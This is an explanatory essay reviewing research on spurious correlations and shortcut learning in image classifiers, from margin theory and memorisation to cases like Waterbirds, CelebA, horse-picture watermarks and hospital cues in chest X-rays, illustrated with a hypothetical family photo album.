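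One of the main experiments is weaker evidence for starvation than it first appears. The researchers trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The digits' colours agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training setup and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. With ordinary training, the network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test. But the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better guide in training, and a perfect statistician with only the training data would also have followed it. The situation is the same as in the hat table, with the face cue at 75%.

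Pezeshki and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. When they added a penalty on large outputs, designed to keep the model's reliance on one feature from preventing it from learning another, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%. They tuned the penalty separately for each class, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the pictures evidently contained information about blond men's hair that ordinary training had not used.

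Gradient starvation does not explain which feature gets ahead in the first place. The feature's strength is meant to determine that, but Hermann and colleagues object that strength mixes predictivity (how well a feature predicts the label) with availability (how easily the model can extract it from the input). A conspicuous feature that predicts the label poorly could therefore be as strong as a faint one that predicts it well.

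### The cheapest way to fit every picture

Nagarajan and colleagues studied a harder problem. In their tasks, the core feature always predicts the label correctly and a linear boundary is enough to use it, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. Neither the training objective nor a preference for simple solutions obviously explains why a classifier would use the spurious feature.

One explanation starts from the margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training example. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training moves a linear classifier towards the widest margin. The classifier with the widest margin has the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If each face were represented by a single number, +1 for children and −1 for adults, this classifier would ignore hats.

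For real images, the weights needed to classify every image correctly grow with the size of the collection. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs. They could not explain it, but they suspect that larger collections contain more of the rare, difficult examples. In the hat family's case, sorting all 1,000 people by face would take large weights. A classifier can instead sort 930 of them by hat and use smaller face weights, just large enough for the 70 counterexamples. The hat and face weights together are smaller than the weights needed to sort everyone by face, so the widest-margin classifier uses the hat.

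The researchers call this gap in the required weights a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for everyone. Their theorem, with hats coded as +1 and bare heads as −1, limits the weight on the hat:

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the hat ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the hat's weight is at least 0.6. Taking the hat off a child then lowers the score by at least 1.2, so a score of 1 falls to −0.2 or below and the label changes to "adult". If r is 0.9, the hat's weight is at most 0.11. The ratio falls as counterexamples become rarer, so the theorem also explains why a model relies more on a stronger association.

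They found a separate problem, which they call statistical skew, even in data without any geometric skew. In the first steps of training, all pictures push on the weights about equally hard. If the hat matches the label in a fraction p of them, the net push on the hat's weight is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.86 for the hat family. Later steps would eventually remove this weight, but the pushes are very small by then, so the hat's influence relative to the face's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve it.

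To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each picture and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Exact duplicates don't change the margin, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious feature. A burst of near-identical shots of a child in a hat probably acts similarly, since every frame affects the classifier's training even though the burst adds hardly any evidence about what children wear.

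The theorems cover only linear classifiers, and the researchers expect classifiers to fail in other ways on real tasks. In one of their tests, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. A network still lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test pictures were greenish. The researchers traced this loss to a link between the label and a subtle difference between colour channels, which counting tints by animal would not have revealed.

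#### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues examine how these problems depend on a model's size. An overparameterised model has more than enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example, if necessary by memorising some of them. Bigger overparameterised models usually do better on average. But when each group had equal total weight in the loss, they did worse on the smallest groups. On the CelebA portraits, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for the large ones that fitted the training data perfectly. With the ordinary, unweighted average loss, worst-group error was high at every size.

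One explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In the hat album with the 80% face cue, a model that sorts by hat has to memorise the 70 counterexamples, while one that sorts by face has to memorise the 200 people whose face cue is wrong. A small model can't memorise either set, and once the 70 counterexamples carry as much weight as everyone else, getting them wrong raises its training loss too much for it to rely on the hat.

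Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when counterexamples were scarce and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the core one. With equal numbers of examples and counterexamples, larger models did better. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that a large enough linear model can get at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Their proof covers only associations much more extreme than the family's, with at most one counterexample in about 2,000 pictures.

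The two accounts differ when the face is a reliable cue. On the account that counts memorised pictures, training favours the face once it misleads in fewer than 7% of pictures. On the margin account, the model can still give the hat some weight even when the face never misleads, because fitting every face exactly takes large weights.

#### The penalty on large weights

According to more recent theory, a routine part of training is another source of the problem. Developers often penalise the sum of the squared weights, which helps a model do well on new data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse how this penalty affects linear regression, where the model predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs.

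One study measures reliance by keeping an example's spurious part and replacing its core part with an unrelated one, as if pasting a truck onto the blue background of a boat picture. If the model's output still varies with the original label, the background must be responsible. The study found that with enough data and no penalty, the model learns essentially none of the spurious association, but that it learns some when a penalty is added.

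A regression with one core and one spurious input shows why. Each input has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label equals the core input. With unlimited data and no penalty, the core input gets a weight of 1 and the spurious one gets 0. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss changes these to 0.725 and 0.225. The spurious input gains weight because it is highly correlated with the core one, so the model can split the weight between them and reduce the sum of squares with little loss of accuracy.

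Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty strength giving the lowest loss on data like the training data lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature, and relies on it more as the penalty grows. A developer who chooses the penalty by testing on held-out data of the same kind will therefore get a model that relies on the feature to some extent. This qualifies the earlier finding that linear models have little shortcut bias, since a penalty is enough to make a linear model use a feature that has no effect on the label. They also show that a certain kind of overparameterised model behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, even if the developer adds none.

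Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced worst-group error in large models, so developers should not necessarily remove the penalty. Sagawa's team trained classifiers with equally weighted groups, whereas Bombari and Mondelli studied regression with the ordinary average loss, and no result yet covers both cases.

### Where in the network the shortcut sits

These accounts mostly treat the network as a whole. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) asked which layers are responsible. They divided each of four image networks into six consecutive blocks and trained matching copies on clean and skewed versions of the same data. Some blocks learned from clean pictures and others from skewed ones, and they used the error on clean test pictures to measure what each block contributed.

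They distinguish two kinds of error, spurious feature encoding and core feature forgetting. Spurious feature encoding is the extra error that arises because earlier blocks trained on skewed data pass the spurious feature to later blocks. Core feature forgetting is the error that remains when the later blocks learn from clean data but the earlier blocks learned from skewed data and may have lost useful information as a result.

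No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. Shallow layers generally encoded the spurious feature, while deeper layers mostly discarded the core one. But where the encoding happened depended heavily on the spurious feature. When the researchers blended a digit into the corner of each photograph, one network did about 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. In the CelebA portraits, where gender was the spurious feature for hair colour, all four networks did roughly 60% of it in the fifth of six blocks. Gender is more abstract than a digit in the corner, so it makes sense that networks encode it later. A hat would probably be encoded somewhere between the two, but nobody has tested this.

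"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word for much of what happens. In the CelebA experiment, between 67% and 88% of it took place in the last block, a single layer that turns the finished features into a label. Using a last layer trained on clean data removed most of the extra error, even though all the earlier blocks had learned from skewed pictures, so the features needed to recognise hair colour were still largely there. However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they had useful features before training on the skewed data. The skew was also severe, as the researchers replaced 127 out of every 128 clean pictures with ones that followed the association.

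### When the output is more skewed than the album

A model can also exaggerate an association in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. For the hats:

amplification = share of people in hats whom the model labels "child" − share of people in hats who are children in the album

The hat rule labels everyone in a hat "child", although only 92% of them are children, so the amplification is 8 percentage points. It also misses the 7% of bareheaded people who are children. This happens even with an optimal classifier, because it has to turn a probability into a single label. If it instead gave each person in a hat a 92% probability of being a child, its average output for that group would match the album.

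Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. They compared each gender's share of an activity in the training labels with its share in the model's predictions. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking but only 16% of the model's predictions.

Amplification can also come from a preference for easier cues, not just from rounding to the likelier label. In Shah's experiment with the noisy feature, an optimal classifier would have used the complex features and amplified nothing. Comparing a model with the optimal classifier for the same data, as Hermann and colleagues do, separates the two causes.

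Amplification can feed back into a personal collection if a photo program labels new pictures and later trains on its own labels. Suppose the program used the hat rule to relabel the family's whole album and nobody corrected it. It would label all 390 people in hats as children and all 610 bareheaded people as adults. The 70 counterexamples would still be in the album, but their new labels would fit the rule, leaving the next model's training data with no evidence against it.

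## How few photographs can teach an association

A classifier can also learn an association that is barely present in the album as a whole. Suppose only one of the hat family's 1,000 photographs contains a purple tent, and it shows a daughter beside it. Counting what appears in the photographs would reveal no notable skew, but the network can still memorise the tent as a sign of "child" and apply that association to strangers near purple tents.

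### One to three pictures in sixty thousand

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, planted spurious associations in three standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, items of clothing, and a mix of animals and vehicles), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures. In each collection, they chose one target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to some of its training pictures. They varied the number of altered pictures from one to 5,000.

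They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, such as a square in a corner, and three were random noise of increasing strength across the whole picture. The seventh looked like a digit one, and they laid it over zeros. To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test pictures and recorded how the probability of the target class changed:

spurious score = share of test pictures for which P(target, with pattern) − P(target, without pattern) > 1 / number of classes

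With ten classes, a picture counts if the pattern adds more than 10 percentage points, even if the final label stays the same.

With the strongest noise, three altered pictures were enough to raise the score significantly in all three collections, and sometimes one was enough. Networks generally learned the noise more readily than the small marks, so a pattern that covers many pixels seems easier to learn than a compact one. They also learned the digit-one pattern as a sign of zero, although it resembles the core feature of another class. On the animals and vehicles, the networks learned the added pattern even though the training software randomly shifted each picture, and the pattern with it.

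Testing on ordinary held-out pictures would not have revealed these associations. For the animals and vehicles, accuracy on such pictures stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% no matter how many training pictures contained a pattern. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the pattern to test pictures from the other classes, and it fell further once about 10 to 100 training pictures had contained it. Learned associations don't explain the whole drop, because the strongest noise also reduced the accuracy of networks trained without it.

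A pattern that repeats pixel for pixel is easy to memorise, but family albums don't contain one. A further experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to a real album, using photographs labelled with both an object and a setting. The researchers removed every training picture with a given setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed one object, such as an aeroplane. They counted how often the network labelled other objects in autumn scenes as aeroplanes. Ten pictures among tens of thousands made a significant difference in five of nine trials, so ordinary photographs can have the effect, though ten did not do so reliably.

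#### Why rarity offers little protection

The same researchers analysed linear regression and found that the effect jumps almost as soon as the share of altered pictures rises above zero, provided the spurious feature stands out from the background noise. A version with one feature shows why. Let the feature be present in a share g of the pictures, with random variation of variance v in every picture, and let λ be the strength of the penalty on squared weights. The other features are already fitted, and they leave an error e on the pictures that contain the feature. The best weight is then:

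weight on the feature = g × e / (g + v + λ)

For the purple tent, g is 0.001. If v + λ is 0.0001, the weight is 0.91e, so one picture teaches the model most of the correction that picture needed. If v + λ is 0.01, the weight falls to 0.09e. The tent's rarity matters little in the first case because the other 999 pictures contain no tents and so provide no evidence against the rule. For a hat, there is evidence against the rule, because 30 adults wear one.

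The tent's weight also depends on the error e. If the daughter's face is already enough to give the right answer, e is zero and the tent gets no weight. In this simplified model, pictures teach incidental features only when the core features are hard to read, such as when a child is photographed from behind.

The formula also implies that a stronger penalty, or noise added to the input, should shrink the weight. Both lowered the spurious score in real networks, but neither removed the association. When a common feature is closely correlated with the core one, the penalty can increase the weight instead, as the regression example in the previous section showed.

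### A pink background and a pair of sunglasses

The best-known case involves a real photograph. In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained a network to recognise well-known people from news photographs. One training picture of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, had a distinctive pink background. The researchers then mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the answer "Tony Blair". His face had the most influence in three test pictures, but the background did in the pink training picture.

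Yang and colleagues describe this as a classifier that gave Blair's name a higher probability for every picture with a pink background. The published illustration shows only what the network used on one picture from its own training set. The planted patterns make the broader claim plausible, but confirming it would require putting other people's faces on pink backgrounds and checking whether the network gave Blair's name a higher probability.

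The collection in the paper's main experiments was about as small as a family's, with 1,140 photographs of five people. The researchers trained their network on a quarter of them. It labelled 99.3% of the training photographs correctly, compared with 82.9% of the test photographs.

Leino and Fredrikson were studying membership inference, which means working out whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. They give a hypothetical example with sunglasses. Suppose celebrities wear them in 10% of all their pictures, but one celebrity wears them in 30% of the training pictures. Take a picture of that celebrity which is equally likely to come from the training set or from elsewhere:

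P(from the training set given sunglasses) = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%

The hats work the same way. If a picture of a child is equally likely to come from the hat family's collection or the neighbours', and the child is wearing a hat, the chance that the picture is the hat family's is 90 / (90 + 20), or 82%.

An attacker won't know these rates but can estimate them from the model. Leino and Fredrikson trained comparison models on other data of the same kind and looked for features that the target model weighted differently. In the simplest linear case, the evidence from each feature is proportional to the difference between its weights in the target and comparison models. The attack requires access to the target model's parameters, but not to any of its training pictures.

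On average, an attacker can learn only a little about which examples a model was trained on. With artificial data, even an attacker who knew the true rates was right 61.8% of the time for a training set of 100 examples and 56.8% for one of 400, compared with 50% for guessing. This trend suggests that small collections are more exposed. Averages can also understate the risk, because Leino and Fredrikson reasonably count one confident identification as a breach of privacy, and unusual pictures are the most likely to allow one. Yang and colleagues found that when only a few pictures had been altered, a membership attack was generally more accurate on those than on the rest.

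A stranger with access to the family's classifier could therefore learn about both habits and single events by adding hats, tents or beaches to test pictures and seeing which raised the probability of "child". A strong response to hats would suggest how these parents dress their children. A strong response to purple tents would suggest that at least one picture of a child with such a tent exists, and perhaps that the family went camping. The stranger has to guess what to try because the classifier outputs only labels and probabilities, whereas image generators taught from a few photographs can reproduce parts of them. A strong response is also only a hint, since a network might favour "child" for bright colours in general.

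### Recovering a subject from its background

Telling whether a model has memorized one picture or learned a general pattern requires a second model for comparison. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) uses such a comparison to test self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels. Training makes an encoder produce similar numbers for different crops of the same picture, so a patch of water and the swan beside it end up with similar numbers, whether or not swans usually appear with water.

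The researchers split ImageNet into three sets with no pictures in common and trained two networks in the same way, one on the first set and one on the second. From a picture in the first set, they cut out a piece of background that did not overlap the labelled object. Each network turned this piece into numbers, and the researchers found the pictures in the third set whose numbers were closest. They took the most common label among those pictures as the network's answer. Each network's answer could be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

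| Network trained on the picture | Network trained on other pictures | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correlation |
| Right | Wrong | Memorisation |
| Wrong | Right | Chance |
| Wrong | Wrong | No association |

Two pictures of dams illustrate the difference. The background piece from one contained concrete, and both networks linked it to dams. The piece from the other contained only water. The comparison network placed it near turtles and submarines, while the network trained on the picture returned only dams.

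With a training method called VICReg, more than 15% of the training pictures were classed as memorised after 1,000 passes through the data. Fewer than 5% fell in the chance row, so Meehan and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised at least 10% of its training set. The network could also memorise finer details than the labels recorded. ImageNet has one label for all badgers, but the network, given only the background, retrieved European badgers for pictures of European ones and American badgers for pictures of American ones.

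Longer training made this much worse. Among the 20% of pictures with the most confident answers, the accuracy gap between the two networks grew from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures had almost no effect on this gap, although it more than halved the difference between training and test accuracy, the usual sign of memorisation.

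Two of their findings count against applying these figures directly to a child-or-adult classifier. A network trained with labels showed a much smaller gap than VICReg did. Also, most of the measurements used the network's final layers, which developers often discard after training. Removing those layers reduced the effect considerably, although the researchers could still reconstruct some training pictures from the remaining layers. Adapting a trained network to a labelling task narrowed the gap at first, but the gap was almost back to its original size after 20 passes.

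#### Captions in place of backgrounds

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to CLIP-type networks in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*. They gave the network the caption of a training picture, retrieved the closest pictures from a separate public set, and checked how many of the original picture's objects also appeared in the retrieved ones. Captions seldom list everything in a picture, so matches on objects the caption leaves out can reveal memory of the picture. The researchers again subtracted the result for a network trained on different captioned pictures. Memorisation was still significant when the training set contained 50 million captioned pictures.

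The method counts only objects. *Captured by Captions* (2025) criticizes it for ignoring spatial relationships and visual patterns. In a family's photos, it could detect a hat that the caption left out, but it would miss that a child usually stands at the edge of the group.

Training a second large network is expensive, and impossible for anyone without the original data. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a simpler program that predicts the object from the background. They count a picture as memorised if the right label can be worked out from the model's numbers for the background when the most common label for that kind of background would be wrong. The new test gave similar overall results to the old one, and showed that publicly released models memorise less than similar models trained on part of the data. The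 larger training sets may explain the difference, but Meehan's team saw no such decline in memorisation between training sets of 100,000 and 500,000 pictures.

The definition treats the hats and the tent differently. If a model recovers "child" from a crop that shows only a hat, that is correlation, because 92% of the hats in the album are on children. If it recovers "child" from the bare top of the head of one of the 40 hatless children, it has memorised the picture, because the album's statistics point to "adult". This distinction matters less for privacy than for measurement. A comparison model trained on the same family's other pictures would also learn to associate hats with children, so the test would subtract that association as ordinary correlation, even though outsiders could learn something about the family from it.

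### When a class has only a few pictures

A classifier trained on few pictures of a class can rely on incidental features even if none of the pictures is unusual. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, argue that the few pictures of a rare class often share a setting, so the setting looks like a reliable cue. In their example, a network recognises a rarely pictured speedboat largely by the ocean, whereas it recognises a frequently pictured fish by the fish itself.

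Some of this sameness is chance, as when the child happens to wear a hat on all three outings. Many other features can coincide in the same way. If 100 features each have an even chance of being present on any occasion, 12 or 13 will on average be present on all three. With ten occasions, the expected number drops to 0.1.

To look for the effect, Wan and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR100, which has equal numbers of pictures in 100 classes, and another on a version with pictures removed from most classes. For each picture, they mapped the regions that supported the correct label and compared the two networks' maps. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare ones. For pictures from rare classes, they also mapped the regions that supported the common class the second network rated most likely. This map matched the first network's map better than the second network's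 map for the rare class did. That suggests the second network could still find the object but had associated the rare label with something else.

The comparison is indirect because a mismatch shows only that the network relies on a different part of the image, which could be another part of the object instead of the background. The researchers treat agreement with the balanced network only as a proxy for shortcut reliance.

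A household would probably face a harder version of the problem. Wan and colleagues assume that a rare class's pictures are a fair sample of that class. But a great-aunt who visited once may appear in six pictures, all in the same armchair, so the armchair predicts her name as well as her face does.

None of these experiments used a household's collection, which differs in ways that could make an association easier or harder to learn. Each picture has far more weight in training in an album of 1,000 than in a collection of 60,000, and a burst of forty shots can repeat the purple tent forty times. On the other hand, a real tent looks different as the light and angle change, unlike a planted pattern, and an existing network adapted for a few passes has less opportunity to memorise than one trained for a thousand passes.

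Testing a real album would also require changing the déjà vu design. A random split would put some shots of the tent in each half, so both networks would learn it and the test would report a correlation. Researchers would have to split the album by outing, with every picture of the camping trip in the same half.

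## What has been measured in image classifiers

Wildlife researchers can split their photos by location more easily than a family can split an album by outing, because their cameras are fixed in place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) split photos this way in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to compare a network's errors at the sites it was trained on with its errors at new sites.

### Backgrounds

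Their pictures came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer chooses the moment, but every picture from one camera shows the same rocks and bushes, and each site has its own mix of species, so the scenery helps predict which animal is in the picture. The team further trained a network already trained on ImageNet, using pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, to sort animals into 15 classes.

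On other days at the same ten sites, the network got 19.1% of the pictures wrong. At nine new sites in the same region, it got 41.0% wrong. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, cut these figures by more than half, to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so Beery and colleagues doubted that it explained the gap. Lighting and camera type also vary from site to site, and a cropped picture still shows some ground around the animal, so the experiment does not measure how much of the gap is due to the background.

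The gap may also be larger in practice, because for the new-site figures the team chose when to stop training by checking the network at one further site outside the training set. A developer with pictures from only the ten training sites couldn't do that. Researchers still use these pictures for harder tests. For example, *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to study the effect of moving a classifier from one continent to another.

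Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, set out to measure the effect of the background alone. They cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted each one onto a background from another picture. In one version the new background came from the same class, and in the other it came from a class drawn at random.

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

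Both the same-class and random-background versions contain pasted objects, so rough edges and traces of the old background should affect them about equally. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of those with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. Of the roughly 20 points lost with random backgrounds, about 14 were also lost with same-class backgrounds, which leaves about 6 that a misleading background could explain.

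The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on all of ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes alone. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference. Replacing the nine broad classes with 144 narrow ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and using sixteen times as many pictures hardly changed it.

Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed classified 40–50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of that accuracy may come from the size of the hole left by the object, since a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored 23% on pictures with the objects removed.

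For 87.5% of objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made the network assign the background's class to the image. This is the study's most quoted figure, but it is a worst case. One background, taken from an insect picture, caused the network to classify 52% of the other objects as insects. An ordinary user wouldn't search for such a background but may already have one in their photos. A beach that appears behind children in many of a family's pictures, for example, could have the same effect.

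Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network needed the background for about 35% of the pictures. They counted a picture if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background. Some of those failures must be due to the cutting and pasting, so 35% is probably too high. To separate such effects, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each object on neutral backgrounds as controls: plain black, plain white and random noise.

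Waterbirds, a test that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019, uses the same cut-and-paste technique but puts the association into the training data. They pasted birds onto photographs of water or land, usually matching waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on test pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

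### Hair colour and gender

Blond men are rare in the CelebA portraits, though nobody introduced this association between hair colour and gender deliberately. When Sagawa's team trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in these portraits, it scored 94.8% overall but only 41.1% on its worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment.

The network had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures of blond men. It had therefore learned the right answers for those particular men without learning to recognise blond hair on others. Checking each group's accuracy on the training pictures would not have revealed the problem.

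The team also tried to prevent memorisation in two common ways, by penalising large weights much more strongly and by stopping training early. All the networks in this table minimised the ordinary average loss.

| Training | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
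| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

Overall accuracy on Waterbirds varies by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy varies by more than fifty. On CelebA, the network with the best overall score does worse on its worst group than the network with the usual settings. The strong penalty has the opposite effect here from the one it had when Sagawa's team gave the groups equal weight. With an average loss, a network that can no longer memorise the exceptions loses accuracy on them, because they are too few to add much to the average.

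The association between gender and hair colour is more like the one between hats and childhood than an association with a pasted lake is. Gender and hair colour are both properties of the person, so cropping the picture to the person doesn't separate them.

### Texture

A classifier can go wrong even when it relies on a real feature of an object, such as an elephant's skin. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which texture and shape disagreed, and compared how people and ImageNet-trained networks classified them. One picture showed a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, leaving 0.1% for all other classes, including every breed of cat.

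The networks favoured texture across these pictures, whereas people relied on shape. The same ResNet-50 design learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet redrawn in different styles, so the design did not force the preference for texture.

It is debatable whether texture is a spurious feature here. Elephant skin appears with elephants in nearly every real photograph, so relying on it fails only on unusual material such as drawings, toys and pictures made to trick the classifier. By the definition used for the hats, texture is spurious for a program that must recognise a plush elephant but harmless for one that counts animals in a reserve. The cat experiment did not test human faces, but a child-or-adult classifier could have the same problem if it relied on smooth skin, because many phones smooth adults' faces automatically.

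### Marks left by the source

Some cues have nothing to do with the scene. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs from Flickr, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a lower corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that horse pictures in particular often had these copyright watermarks, and that the organisers and participants of the competition built on this collection overlooked them for many years.

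In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) mapped which parts of a picture most influenced a classifier's answer, and found that it was using a source tag in the pictures to recognise horses. To check this, they edited the pictures. Removing the tag made the classifier much less likely to answer "horse", and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its owner's reactions.

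The classifier was of an older type that summarises small patches of a picture in a list of numbers called a Fisher vector, though people often retell this as a story about deep learning. The deep network that the team tested on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. However, it used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes by blue borders. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions.

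Other deep networks have also learned to respond to the watermark on horse pictures. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained VGG16 on the collection and found that the watermark contributed strongly to the answer "horse" in the picture it examined. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to pick out horse pictures as unusual among ImageNet pictures, and the network responded to watermarks, bars, grids and fences. The choice of network can therefore determine which shortcut is learned, but a deep network doesn't reliably ignore the watermark.

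#### Hospitals in chest X-rays

X-rays contain traces of the hospital that took them, much as family photographs contain traces of the camera. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Recognising the source of an X-ray was therefore a good way to predict pneumonia, and a network trained to do this misidentified only 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai.

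Zech and colleagues measured pneumonia detection by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1. They trained a separate network on X-rays from each of the two larger sources and a third on both together.

| Tested on | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
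|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | | | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

In this study, the network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixed test of Mount Sinai and NIH patients, and 0.815 in Indiana. Summaries usually cite this drop, but the network did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital alone, where its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The 0.931 was inflated because the network could score higher on the mixed test by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the contents of the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same test.

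Both networks trained on a single hospital source also did significantly worse on the other large source, but not significantly worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients' X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To test the cause, the researchers drew 10,000 patients from each of the two large sources and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on a mixed test from the two sources. When the rate was 9% in one and 1% in the other, the score on the mixed test rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

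Pooling two families' albums could have the same effect. If one household has toddlers and the other is a retired couple, a classifier could use the wallpaper to tell the households apart and so predict "child". A held-out test on the pooled pictures would reward recognising wallpaper, but testing within each household would not.

### Tumours whose features occur together

Pathologists examine tumour slices under a microscope, and separate molecular tests look for biomarkers, features such as mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. Several groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the microscope images alone, which would be faster and cheaper. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026) examined what such networks had learned and found associations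 that no hospital had introduced.

The researchers found that biomarkers depend strongly on one another and on other features of the tumour. A network meant to detect one biomarker can therefore score well by detecting features that occur with it. The University of Warwick's account of the work, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), gives the example of mutations in the BRAF gene. They often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network might use visible signs of the instability to predict the mutation, and would then make mistakes on patients who have only one of the two.

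The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Its main test measured accuracy within subgroups, such as tumours with microsatellite instability, where the instability can't help predict the mutation because every patient has it. Dawood and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially in such subgroups and varied with the status of the related biomarkers. A single drop would be weak evidence of a shortcut, because a subgroup may be harder to predict for other reasons. Drops across several cancers, datasets and types of model are more convincing.

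The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the tumour's grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. The University of Warwick reports that for certain tasks the networks scored just over 80% and grade alone about 75%. The networks therefore added about five percentage points, though 80% looks like evidence that a network can detect a mutation when it is reported without the score for grade. The equivalent check for the family album is to report the hat rule's 93% beside any score for a child-or-adult classifier.

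Dawood and colleagues conclude that current networks cannot replace molecular tests but may help, if used with caution, to decide which patients to test first. These associations are part of the disease's biology, unlike the horse tags, and will often hold in other hospitals too. They can still mislead a doctor who is choosing treatment for an individual patient.

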